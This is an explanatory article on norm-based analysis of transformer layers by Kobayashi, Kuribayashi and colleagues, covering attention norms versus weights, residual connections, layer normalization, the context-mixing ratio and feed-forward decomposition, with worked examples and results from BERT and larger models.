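# Norm-based analysis of transformer layers by Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues: residual connections, layer normalization and feed-forward blocks

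## The starting point in 2020: measuring attention by vector length

Norm-based analysis measures how much each input token contributes to the vectors inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits a vector into one part per input token and takes the length (the Euclidean norm) of each part as that token's contribution. Goro Kobayashi, Tatsuki Kuribayashi, Sho Yokoi and Kentaro Inui, all at Tohoku University in Japan, introduced the method in 2020 for attention, the component of a transformer that moves information between tokens. They later extended it to the rest of the transformer layer in papers at EMNLP (2021) and ICLR (2024). Kobayashi is the first author of all three papers, which share a code repository.

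### What a transformer layer computes

A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors, and each layer takes in and outputs one vector per token. BERT-base, the main model in the 2020 study, has 12 layers. Google trained it mostly to fill in masked words.

A transformer layer has two main components. Attention mixes information across positions, so the vector for "bank" can take in information from "river" a few words earlier. The feed-forward network, a small two-layer network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

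Each component has a residual connection and a layer normalization around it. The residual connection adds the component's input to its output. Layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each dimension by a learned weight (gamma) and adds a learned bias. BERT normalizes after the residual addition, which for attention gives LN(x + ATTN(x)). Most recent large language models normalize before the component, as in x + ATTN(LN(x)), usually with a simpler variant that does not subtract the mean. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) points out that normalizing first removes a vector's magnitude before each attention and feed-forward step, so only its direction matters there.

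The 2020 paper analyzes only attention, leaving out the residual connections, layer normalization and feed-forward blocks around it. This omission turned out to matter, because the follow-up, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), found that attention's mixing between tokens affects the vectors less than researchers had assumed.

Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel, 12 per layer in BERT-base. For each position i, a head computes a query vector from the token at i and a key vector from every token j. It takes the dot product of query and key, divides by the square root of their dimension, and passes the scores through a softmax. The results are the attention weights $\alpha_{i,j}$, numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 for each position i. The head also turns every token vector $x_j$ into a value vector, multiplies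 each value by its weight, sums them, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W^O$:

$$y_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,(x_j W^V + b^V)\Big)\, W^O$$

### Why weights alone mislead

Before 2020, researchers who wanted to know which tokens attention drew on mostly looked at the weights. They drew attention maps, tables whose cell (i, j) says how much input token j contributes to the output at position i, and filled the cells with $\alpha_{i,j}$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, objected that this ignores half of the calculation. Matrix multiplication is linear, so the output matrix can move inside the sum:

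$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Written like this, the output is a sum of vectors, one for each input token. Token j contributes the vector $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$, whose length is $\alpha_{i,j}\,\|f(x_j)\|$. A token with a large attention weight therefore adds little if $f(x_j)$ is short.

For example, an attention head might have two input tokens. The first has weight 0.9 and transformed vector (0.1, 0), and the second has weight 0.1 and transformed vector (3, 4), whose length is 5. Multiplying each vector by its weight gives (0.09, 0) and (0.3, 0.4), with lengths 0.09 and 0.5. The output is their sum, (0.39, 0.4). Nearly all of it comes from the second token, although a map of attention weights would rank the first token higher.

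The same step works for all heads of a layer together, because their outputs add up. A token's contribution is then the length of the sum of its vectors over the heads, $\|\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j} f^h(x_j)\|$. If two heads contribute opposite vectors for the same token, the sum is short, so the measured contribution is small.

Two long shares from different tokens cancel in the output when they point in opposite directions, but both keep their large norms. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) tested how much this matters in *Contribution Weights*. They chose tokens by several measures of importance, set their value vectors to zero in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Weight times length identified the important tokens better than weight alone, which supports the 2020 argument on much newer models.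 A measure that also accounts for how far each share points along the output did better still, and direction brought the largest single improvement. Their main test left out the tokens with extreme attention weights discussed below.

### Results on BERT

The argument would matter little in practice if all transformed vectors had about the same length. Kobayashi and colleagues checked this first, using 992 Wikipedia sequences of up to 128 tokens that earlier researchers had used to study BERT's weights. Each sequence contained two consecutive paragraphs, with a classification token at the front and a separator token after each paragraph. Within a head, the standard deviation of $\|f(x)\|$ was on average 22% of its mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

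The separator token gave the clearest contrast between weights and norms. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that BERT's heads put very large weights on it, but that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions of masked words. They suggested that attending to the separator is a "no-op", which lets a head add nothing when the other tokens contain nothing relevant to it. The weights alone could not confirm this, because they must sum to 1, so a head always puts weight on some token and normally adds information from that token.

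Kobayashi and colleagues reproduced the large weights on the separator but found that its contribution was small. Over all 144 heads, the Spearman rank correlation between $\alpha$ and $\|f(x)\|$ was -0.69 for the separator, so its vector tended to be short where its weight was high. The correlation was -0.34 for the classification token, -0.25 for commas and periods, and -0.06 for all other tokens. Short vectors therefore offset large weights only for a handful of special or very common tokens. For an ordinary word, the weight is almost unrelated to the vector's length, so an analyst needs to measure both.

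These tokens are also among the most frequent in BERT's training text, so Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether vector length varies with word frequency in general. They ranked words from most to least frequent and averaged each token's vector length and attention weight over all heads. Frequency rank correlated with vector length at 0.75, meaning that rarer words had longer vectors, but with attention weight at only 0.06. Without the special tokens, periods and commas, the correlation with weight rises to 0.28 and the correlation with length falls only to 0.69. The heavily weighted special tokens therefore obscure a weak effect of frequency on attention weights, though the model discounts common words mostly through vector length.

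Researchers have since found the same mismatch in large language models, where they call a token that receives very large weights but contributes little an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) treats this mismatch as the defining property. The sink is often the first token of the text, and Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, found that its value vector was roughly 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in five open-weight models. Researchers disagree about whether such a short vector does anything. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports zeroing the sink's value vector in heads where the sink took more than 75% of the weight, and concludes that the vector carries no useful semantic information in those heads. Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the vector across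 layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, and perplexity rose steadily. They attribute this to the vector's direction, which is slightly opposed to the other tokens' vectors and so cancels noise from many small weights. The two interventions cover different sets of heads, so both findings may hold. Either way, a small norm is good evidence that a token contributes little to the sum, but weaker evidence that the model could do without that contribution.

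### The 2020 argument against plain gradients

The main alternative to reading attention weights was gradient-based attribution, which scores an input by how fast the output changes as the input changes. Let p be the probability a model gives to some output word, and x the vector of an input word. The plain gradient, $\partial p/\partial x$, has one entry per dimension of x, and a common way to get a single score is to average the absolute values of the entries. Gradient × input takes the dot product of the gradient and the vector, $\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}\cdot x$. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019) proposed this product for translation models. One attraction is that the product keeps its sign, so an input word that lowers the probability gets a negative score.

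Kobayashi and colleagues argued that the plain gradient, like the plain weight, ignores the size of the input vector. Suppose an output is a weighted sum, $b = \sum ka$. The gradient of b with respect to one input a is k, whatever the size of a, so scoring a by k is like scoring a token by $\alpha$ without $\|f(x)\|$. In the two-token example above, differentiating the output with respect to the transformed vectors gives 0.9 and 0.1, the same misleading ranking as the weights.

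The authors add in a footnote that this is a linear example, that real attention differs from it in this respect, and that the connection to gradients needs more study. In a real head, a change to $x_j$ also changes the query-key scores, which shifts the weights of every other token through the softmax. The gradient with respect to $x_j$ also contains the matrices $W^V$ and $W^O$, so it is more than a copy of $\alpha$, even though it does not depend on the size of the input in the way a norm depends on the size of a share.

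The objection does not apply to gradient × input. In the linear example, that method multiplies k by a, which gives exactly the input's part of the sum. This is the quantity norm-based analysis is meant to measure, and gradient × input also keeps its sign. But a formula that is exact for a linear sum can fail badly in a deep network. When Ding and colleagues matched words in a German-to-English transformer, gradient × input had an error rate of 77.7, against 51.1 for the plain gradient and 53.4 for the attention weights of the last layer. They attributed this to the transformer's strong non-linearity, which means that the slope at one point poorly describes the function around it. To correct for this, they used SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from 30 copies of the input vectors, each with random noise added. This lowered the error rate of both gradient methods to 36.4.

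### The word-alignment test

Ding's numbers come from word alignment, the task of matching each word of a translation to its source word. People have aligned sentence pairs by hand, so researchers can check an attribution method against their alignments. Kobayashi and colleagues ran the same kind of test. They trained German-to-English transformers on the Europarl corpus of parliamentary proceedings, with five random seeds, and had each model produce the reference translation word by word. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest attention weight, or the largest norm, in the attention that connects the two languages.

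The score is the alignment error rate, where lower is better. Annotators mark some links as sure (S) and a wider set as possible (P), and for a set of predicted links A the rate is

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

usually given as a percentage.

At each step, the model takes in the English word it has just produced and outputs the next one, so "for every English word" can refer to either the input word or the output word. When the input is "a" and the output is "student", the earlier layers concentrate on "ein" and the later ones on "Schüler". The results differ widely depending on whether the German word is matched to the input word or the output word.

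| Method | English word used | Alignment error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, best layer | output | 47.7 |
| Norms, best layer | output | 41.4 |
| SmoothGrad, from Ding and colleagues | output | 36.4 |
| Attention weights, best layer | input | 29.8 |
| fast_align | none | 28.4 |
| Norms, best layer | input | 25.0 |
| GIZA++ | none | 21.0 |

In the last column, norms have lower error than weights in both settings. Their error of 25.0 is also lower than that of fast_align, a statistical program built for alignment, though not that of the older GIZA++. The cause is similar to the one in BERT, in that the end-of-sentence token received large weights but its short transformed vectors offset them. With the input word, norms lowered the error by 4.8 points. The standard deviation across the five seeds was 3.7 for weights and 1.5 for norms, so the advantage looks real but not enormous.

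The choice of word matters more than the choice of measure. Switching from the output word to the input word cut the error for attention weights from 47.7 to 29.8, without using norms. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, independently found that the same switch helps, and reached 20.9 on German to English with attention weights alone. They chose the layer without human labels, by checking where a German-to-English model and an English-to-German model agreed best. Their ordinary weight baseline, at 33.3, was already far better than Kobayashi's 47.7, so scores from the two set-ups are not directly comparable. Still, the results of Chen and colleagues show that attention weights can give good alignments.

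For the same reason, the test is weak evidence against gradients. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that norms with the input word beat the gradient-based method, SmoothGrad (25.0 against 36.4, where lower is better). But a gradient score explains the word the model outputs, and norms with the output word scored 41.4, worse than SmoothGrad. The norm and SmoothGrad figures also come from separately trained systems. Direct comparisons on other tasks appeared only from 2022 on.

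With the input word, norms could be used to choose a layer without human labels, because the layer with the largest average norm was also the best layer, at 25.0. The same rule failed with the output word, where it gave 83.0, and Kobayashi and colleagues left the reason open. Ding and colleagues advised against using word alignment as a benchmark for attribution methods at all, because the correct alignment is often ambiguous. They suggested tasks with a clear answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

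## Adding residual connections and layer normalization, 2021

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues extended the 2020 analysis from attention alone to the whole attention block, including its residual connection and layer normalization. They wanted to know how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens and how much comes from the token itself.

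### Splitting the attention block exactly

Let $a_{i,j} = \sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j} f^h(x_j)$ be token j's share of the attention output at position i, summed over the heads. The residual connection adds the input vector $x_i$, so the vector that enters layer normalization is

$$y = \sum_{j \neq i} a_{i,j} + (a_{i,i} + x_i)$$

This is still a sum with one term per token. The residual connection changes only the token's own term.

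Layer normalization looks harder to split, because it divides by a standard deviation, and the standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $m(y)$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $s(y)$ is their standard deviation and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The mean causes no trouble, because it is linear: the mean of a sum of vectors is the sum of their means. The standard deviation does not need splitting at all. Once the model has computed y, $s(y)$ is a single number, and it divides every term alike. If $y_j$ is token j's term in y, its share of the output is

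$$g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j g_y(y_j) + \beta$$

The shares and the bias $\beta$, which belongs to no token, add up to the output without any approximation.

The split exactly describes what the model added up in one run on one text. Removing a token would change the attention weights and $s(y)$, which affects every other token's share. The shares therefore cannot be used to predict what the model would have computed without that token.

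### The context-mixing ratio

To summarize each position in one number, Kobayashi and colleagues grouped the shares into two vectors. The context share is the sum of the shares of all other tokens. The own share combines what the token receives from itself through attention and through the residual connection. The context-mixing ratio is

$$r_i = \frac{\|\text{context share}\|}{\|\text{context share}\| + \|\text{own share}\|}$$

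Both lengths are divided by $s(y)$, which cancels in the ratio. Layer normalization can therefore change the ratio only through mean subtraction and gamma, which scales some dimensions more than others.

For example, in a model with four dimensions, attention might produce a context share of (0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5) and an own share of (0.2, 0, -0.2, 0). The input vector $x_i$ is (2, -2, 1, -1), and gamma is (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5). The two shares and $x_i$ all have mean zero, so mean subtraction leaves them unchanged.

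| Components included | Context share | Length | Own share | Length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | (0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5) | 1.00 | (0.2, 0, -0.2, 0) | 0.28 | 78% |
| With the residual | (0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5) | 1.00 | (2.2, -2, 0.8, -1) | 3.24 | 24% |
| With gamma | (0.5, 0.5, -0.25, -0.25) | 0.79 | (2.2, -2, 0.4, -0.5) | 3.04 | 21% |

The residual connection lowers the ratio the most, because $x_i$ is much longer than anything attention produces. Gamma lowers the ratio a little further because it halves the last two dimensions, which hold half of the context share's squared length but only about a sixth of the own share's. Dividing both lengths by the standard deviation of y, which is 1.72 here, would leave the 21% unchanged.

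*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) had already included the residual connection in attention maps by replacing each attention matrix A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix. This assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer, whatever the lengths of the vectors. Under that assumption, the ratio is exactly half of the attention weight on other tokens, so it cannot exceed 50%. The equal split is still used, for example in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies it to a vision transformer.

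### The ratio in BERT and RoBERTa

Kobayashi and colleagues report studying 32 masked language models, which are trained to fill in hidden words. They included BERT in sizes from 2 to 24 layers, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a later model with nearly the same architecture. They ran the models on the 992 Wikipedia sequences from the 2020 study and on 872 to 1,000 examples from each of three other datasets: movie reviews, news, and a language-inference corpus covering ten genres. The table gives the mean ratio on Wikipedia, in percent.

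| Measure | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-tiny | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 95.8 | 96.7 |
| Attention norms | 85.2 | 87.0 | 90.4 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Weights with the equal split | 48.6 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Norms with the residual | 22.3 | 19.1 | 37.8 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| Norms with the residual and normalization | 18.8 | 14.9 | 37.3 | 16.2 | 19.7 |

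An attention map of BERT-base suggests that nearly everything in a token's new vector comes from other tokens. When the analysis also includes the residual connection and layer normalization, the contribution from other tokens is less than a fifth of the combined length of that contribution and the token's own, and the map shows little more than a diagonal line. Assuming an equal split between the two overestimates mixing by a factor of about two and a half.

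The average hardly depends on the text or the training run. BERT-base averaged between 18.3% and 18.8% on all four datasets, although their average length ranged from 21 to 122 tokens. The 25 retrained copies averaged 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Individual tokens vary far more, from 1.3% to 61.3% on Wikipedia.

Part of this variation is related to depth, with early layers mixing more than late ones. The rank correlation between depth and mixing ratio is -0.67 in BERT-base and -0.98 in RoBERTa-base. In BERT-base's middle and late layers, the mask token, which stands in for a hidden word, has a ratio of 19–30%, against 15–20% for tokens overall. The other models and datasets show the same tendency. A model can only guess a hidden word from its context, so the mask token's higher ratio is a useful check on the measure.

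The training task may also explain why the ratio is low. Most tokens in a text are not masked, and for those BERT learns to reproduce the input word, so keeping the input mostly intact helps. This explanation does not directly apply to models that predict the next word, since their output at each position is a different word from the input.

### Why the context share is so short

The residual connection adds attention's output to the input one to one, so a ratio near 50% would be a natural guess. For the ratio to be 22%, the context share must be less than a third as long as the own share. Kobayashi and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention component itself, and first in its value and output matrices. They assumed that all heads use the same weights, which lets them merge the heads' transformations into one function f, and estimated how much f stretches a random input:

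$$\frac{\|f(x)\|}{\|x\|} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here d is the number of dimensions, and the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of f, the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes. A result below 1 means that f shortens vectors on average.

The factor averaged over layers was 0.88 for BERT-base and 0.80 for BERT-large, but 1.86 for BERT-tiny, which also has the highest ratio. The explanation looks plausible within the BERT family, but it fails for RoBERTa-base, where the factor is 1.30 and no layer falls below 1.10. BERT-small has almost the same factor, 1.31, but its ratio with the residual is 29.6%, compared with 19.6% for RoBERTa-base. The effect is also too weak in BERT-base, since shortening a vector to 0.88 of its length would only lower an even split from 50% to about 47%.

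Most of the shortening must have another cause. Kobayashi and colleagues also point to their 2020 finding that attention puts large weights on tokens with short vectors, an effect that *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes in diffusion language models as an approximate "no-op". Averaging is another possible cause, but the paper does not test it. Attention outputs a weighted average of many vectors, and when these point in different directions, the average is shorter than the vectors themselves. The estimate of f also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over all directions, but the paper cites evidence that BERT's token vectors within a sentence point in similar directions.

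The effect of layer normalization varies by model. It lowers the ratio from 19.1% to 14.9% in BERT-large but only from 19.8% to 19.7% in RoBERTa-large. Kobayashi et al. say that gamma shrinks the vector from attention. Because $s(y)$ cancels, only gamma and mean subtraction could be responsible, but they did not measure the two separately. Evidently, some models learn to suppress context with gamma or the mean, but this is not a general property of layer normalization.

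### Word frequency

In BERT-base, the representations of common words draw more on context, and less on the word itself, than those of rare words. Ranking words from most to least frequent, Kobayashi and colleagues found a correlation of -0.84 between rank and mixing ratio with the residual connection included. They compare this to the standard practice of giving common words less weight when summarizing a text or turning a sentence into one vector.

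The correlation weakens to -0.54 when layer normalization is included, and it averages only -0.36 across the 25 retrained copies of BERT-base. It is stronger in BERT-large (-0.71), near zero in BERT-medium (-0.02), and positive in BERT-small (0.19), BERT-mini (0.42) and BERT-tiny (0.24). Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that only models with enough capacity learn to discount common words. They could not test RoBERTa, because counting word frequencies would have required reproducing its training data. The size explanation is reasonable but thinly supported, since it rests on two large BERT models and four small ones.

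### Why models survive losing their attention patterns

In 2019, several groups reported that transformers hardly need the attention patterns they learn. Michel et al. and Kovaleva et al. removed the patterns of many heads or replaced them with uniform weights, and performance barely changed or improved. Toneva and Wehbe found that uniform attention in BERT's early layers made its vectors better at predicting human brain activity. Kobayashi et al. offer the low mixing ratio as a possible explanation. If attention supplies only a small part of each vector, changing the attention pattern can change only a small part of it.

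This probably explains some of the robustness, but the 2021 paper did not test it by intervention, and some of the evidence fits it poorly. Uniform attention still brings in context, so those experiments show that the choice of tokens matters little, which is separate from how much context enters. Heads may also be redundant. The brain-activity result concerns early layers, where the mixing ratio is highest and changes to attention should matter most. A small contribution from context can also be essential, as it must be for the mask token, whose own input vector contains no information about the hidden word.

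### Small steps add up

A ratio of 18.8% applies to a single layer. In layer 8, for example, the token's own share is computed from the vector that layer 7 produced. The ratio counts that whole vector as the token's own, even though it already contains context from all the earlier layers.

A rough calculation shows how quickly mixing accumulates. If each attention block in BERT-base replaced 18.8% of a token's vector with context, and nothing else changed the vector, then after 12 layers $0.812^{12}$, or about 8%, of it would have passed only through residual connections and the token's attention to itself. The same calculation with each model's own ratio gives about 2% for the 24 layers of BERT-large and 39% for the two layers of BERT-tiny. BERT-large, which has the lowest ratio per layer, could therefore well mix the most overall. These numbers only illustrate the trend, because vector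 lengths do not add up like percentages and the calculation ignores the feed-forward blocks.

Counting routes through the network leads to the same conclusion. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) note in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* that information can pass each layer through either attention or the residual connection, which gives $2^N$ routes through N layers. Only one of the 4,096 routes through 12 layers avoids attention entirely.

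The 2021 paper cites a finding that fits this picture of gradual mixing. Brunner and colleagues could identify the input token from BERT's internal vector at the same position, most easily in the early layers. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) separated each vector in GPT-2 Medium, a model that predicts the next word, into the original token embedding and a contextual part. The embedding's length stayed near 3.1, while the contextual part grew from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23. The contextual part appears to include everything the network adds to the embedding, feed-forward output as well as attention, so it is an upper limit on mixing between tokens.

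### What length leaves out

The context-mixing ratio compares the lengths of two vectors and ignores the angle between them. Suppose a token's own share is (3, 0). A context share of (0, 1) turns the sum by about 18 degrees, while a context share of (-1, 0) only shortens it to (2, 0). Both cases have a ratio of 25%. But layer normalization removes differences in length, so the second context share would have no effect on the output if we ignore mean subtraction.

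Shares from two other tokens that point in opposite directions also cancel inside the context share. The ratio is then low, which is correct for the net result but hides the large contributions from both tokens. For reasons like this, later methods changed the measure, and *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) replaced Euclidean length with a measure based on the sum of absolute values.

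In GPT-2 Medium, the embedding and the contextual part do partly oppose each other. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and -1 for opposite ones, was about -0.35. At that angle, an embedding of length 3.1 and a contextual part of length 9.7 add up to a vector of length 9.1, shorter than the contextual part alone. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* interprets this as context overwriting the token's identity, which comparing lengths could not detect.

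### Evidence from large language models

The 2021 paper covers only masked language models, the largest with 24 layers. Nobody appears to have published the context-mixing ratio for a large causal model, one that predicts each token from the tokens before it. The decomposition does apply to causal models. Liang and colleagues derived it for Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 to compare attention maps across models, but they reported no ratio.

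Their derivation also shows why BERT's numbers may not transfer. Llama and Qwen normalize before attention, so the share of another token is

$$\frac{\gamma}{\mathrm{RMS}(x_j)} \odot x_j \quad \text{passed through} \quad \sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j} W_V^h W_O^h$$

where RMS is the root mean square of the vector's entries. The residual connection then adds $x_i$ without any normalization. The divisor affects the attention shares but not $x_i$, so it no longer cancels in the ratio. If the vectors grow longer from layer to layer, attention keeps receiving inputs of the same size while the residual gets larger, and the ratio tends to fall. In BERT, normalization after every block prevents this growth.

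Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) made the closest measurement in a large model, in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. On ten math problems, they divided the length of attention's output by the length of the residual vector at each layer of Llama 3.1 70B. This ratio stayed fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop resembles BERT's decline with depth, but the quantity is different because attention's output includes the token's attention to itself.

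*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) also describes broad mixing in early layers, then middle layers where attention sinks limit mixing. But *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the 2025 paper's mixing score is the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly a head spreads its weight. A head that attends only to the previous token has zero entropy, even though it takes everything from another token. The score also leaves out vector lengths, so the 2020 objection to attention weights applies to it.

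Csordás and colleagues also measured the direction of each layer's output relative to the residual vector. In much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, the output pointed partly against that vector, which they interpret as erasing information. Around the middle this reversed, and later layers reinforced what was already there. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found the same change in Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In all but one of their 36 combinations of model and task, the change came between 56% and 75% of the way through the network.

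Successive layers can also counteract each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) counted how often the contributions of two neighboring layers in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, had a cosine similarity below -0.1. The average number of such pairs ranged from under 8 to more than 11, depending on the token. A layer may therefore partly undo a seemingly substantial context contribution from the layer before it, and adding up mixing ratios over layers would count both steps as mixing.

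## Adding the feed-forward block, 2023 to 2024

The 2021 analysis covered the layer only through the attention block. In BERT, each vector then passes through the feed-forward network, a second residual connection and a second layer normalization. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to the whole layer by adding these components in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. They first posted the paper in February 2023, and it became a spotlight paper at ICLR 2024. The same authors had tried the idea on BERT-base in a Japanese conference paper, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2022), *Transformerにおけるフィードフォワードネットの作用* ("The effect of feed-forward networks in the Transformer"), where they noted that feed-forward networks hold more than half of a transformer's trainable parameters, excluding embeddings.

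### How a network that sees one position can change the map

The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so it cannot move information between tokens. It can still change how much each token contributes at a position, because its input is already a sum of contributions from many tokens and it stretches some directions more than others.

Suppose token A contributes the vector (1, 0) at some position and token B contributes (0, 1). A linear map that triples the first dimension turns these into (3, 0) and (0, 1). A's share of the summed lengths rises from 50% to 75%, although nothing has moved between positions.

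If the network were linear, the analysis would need no new method, because a linear map of a sum is the sum of the mapped terms. The actual formula is

$$\mathrm{FF}(y) = g(yW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

In BERT-base, $W_1$ maps the 768-dimensional y to 3,072 hidden neurons, and $W_2$ maps them back to 768 dimensions. The activation function g acts on each hidden neuron separately. Common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU, a smoother version that BERT uses.

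The two matrices can be applied to each token's contribution separately and the results summed without changing the output, but this doesn't work for the activation function. If a hidden neuron receives -3 from token A and 1 from token B, its total input is -2 and ReLU outputs 0. Applying ReLU to the two numbers separately gives 0 and 1, which add up to 1.

### Splitting the activation with integrated gradients

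The analysis therefore needs a rule for dividing g's output among the tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues chose integrated gradients, a gradient-based attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. Where gradient × input uses the slope at a single point, integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. With a baseline of zero, the contribution of input $x_j$ to a function f is

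$$\mathrm{IG}_j = x_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(t x_1, \dots, t x_n)\, dt$$

The method is complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between f at the input and f at the baseline. ReLU and GELU both output 0 for an input of 0, so here the contributions add up to the neuron's whole output.

For one hidden neuron, let $x_j$ be the number that token j's share adds to the neuron's input. The biases can enter as one more term that belongs to no token. The function to explain is then $g(x_1 + \dots + x_n)$. The paper does not work out the integral for this case, but it has a short solution. Write S for the sum of all the terms. At point t on the line, the neuron's input is tS, so the slope is $g'(tS)$ for every token, and

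$$\mathrm{IG}_j = x_j \int_0^1 g'(tS)\, dt = x_j\,\frac{g(S) - g(0)}{S} = x_j\,\frac{g(S)}{S}$$

When S is 0, the factor is $g'(0)$. GELU is $g(S) = S\,\Phi(S)$, where $\Phi(S)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below S. Integrated gradients therefore multiplies every share in a GELU neuron by $\Phi(S)$. For ReLU, the factor is 1 if S is positive and 0 if S is negative.

Within a hidden neuron, the activation never changes the proportions between tokens. It changes their overall balance in the map by passing the values of some neurons and suppressing others, which favors tokens whose shares lie mostly in the neurons it passes. At any one position, the feed-forward network applies the same linear map, $W_1\,\mathrm{diag}(\theta)\,W_2$, to every token's share, where $\theta$ lists the factors of the hidden neurons.

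The following example uses two ReLU neurons, identity matrices for $W_1$ and $W_2$, and no biases.

| | Token A | Token B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before the network | (1, -3) | (2, 1) | (3, -2) |
| Length | 3.16 | 2.24 | |
| Share after the network | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Length | 1 | 2 | |

The second neuron has a negative total, so its factor is 0 and both tokens' shares in it become 0. Token A had most of its length in that neuron, so its part of the combined length falls from 59% to 33%.

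*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple approximation that multiplies every share by the activation's output divided by its input. Kobayashi and colleagues call this rule coarse, but the derivation above shows that it gives the same shares as integrated gradients with a zero baseline, apart from the treatment of biases.

### Other ways to divide the output

The shares add up exactly to the output, but completeness does not determine how to divide it. In the example, token A kept the second neuron's output at zero. Without A, token B would have raised it to 1. Integrated gradients gives A no negative credit for this, because it multiplies both tokens' shares in that neuron by zero.

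The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, adds the tokens one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages those changes over all possible orders. In the second neuron, A changes nothing if it comes first and lowers the output from 1 to 0 if it comes second, so its average is -0.5, while B's is 0.5. The full shares are (1, -0.5) for A and (2, 0.5) for B, which also add up to (3, 0). A's part of the combined length is 35%, close to the 33% from integrated gradients, although the two rules assign different shares in the second neuron.

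In 2022, Kobayashi and colleagues tried both rules on BERT and dropped the Shapley value because it became much slower as texts got longer. An exact calculation for n tokens has to consider $2^n$ subsets, or about a million for 20 tokens. They described the split of the activation as approximate and left a wider comparison of rules to future work.

The choice of baseline is another convention. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, compared baselines for integrated gradients in BERT-base. They split each layer into a first stage, from the token vectors to the outputs of the attention heads, and a second stage covering the rest of the layer. They then checked whether multiplying the contributions from the two stages gave results that agreed with a direct attribution for the whole layer. The baseline for attention mattered most, and using the output token's own vector instead of zero worked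 best. The baseline for the second stage, which contains the feed-forward network, made little difference, and zero was among the best choices. This is mildly reassuring about using zero, though in the second stage they divide credit among attention heads, while Kobayashi and colleagues divide it among tokens.

Many newer models replace the simple activation with a gated one, and for these the single factor no longer works. In SwiGLU, which Llama and Qwen use, each hidden neuron computes $s(U)\,V$, where s is a smooth activation and U and V are two different sums over the tokens. If token j adds $u_j$ to the first sum and $v_j$ to the second, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives

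$$\mathrm{IG}_j = c\,v_j + \big(s(U) - c\big)\frac{V}{U}\,u_j, \qquad c = \int_0^1 s(tU)\, dt$$

The contributions still add up to $s(U)\,V$. But a token's contribution can now grow or shrink relative to the others within a single neuron, depending on how its two terms compare, so the rule of dividing output by input no longer applies.

### How much the map changes

Kobayashi and colleagues measured a component's effect by comparing the attention maps computed before and after it. They defined the contextualization change as one minus the Spearman rank correlation between all cells of the two maps, so a value of 0 means that the component did not change the order of the cells. They measured it in 11 masked language models, including BERT-base, and in two small causal models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and OPT (125 million).

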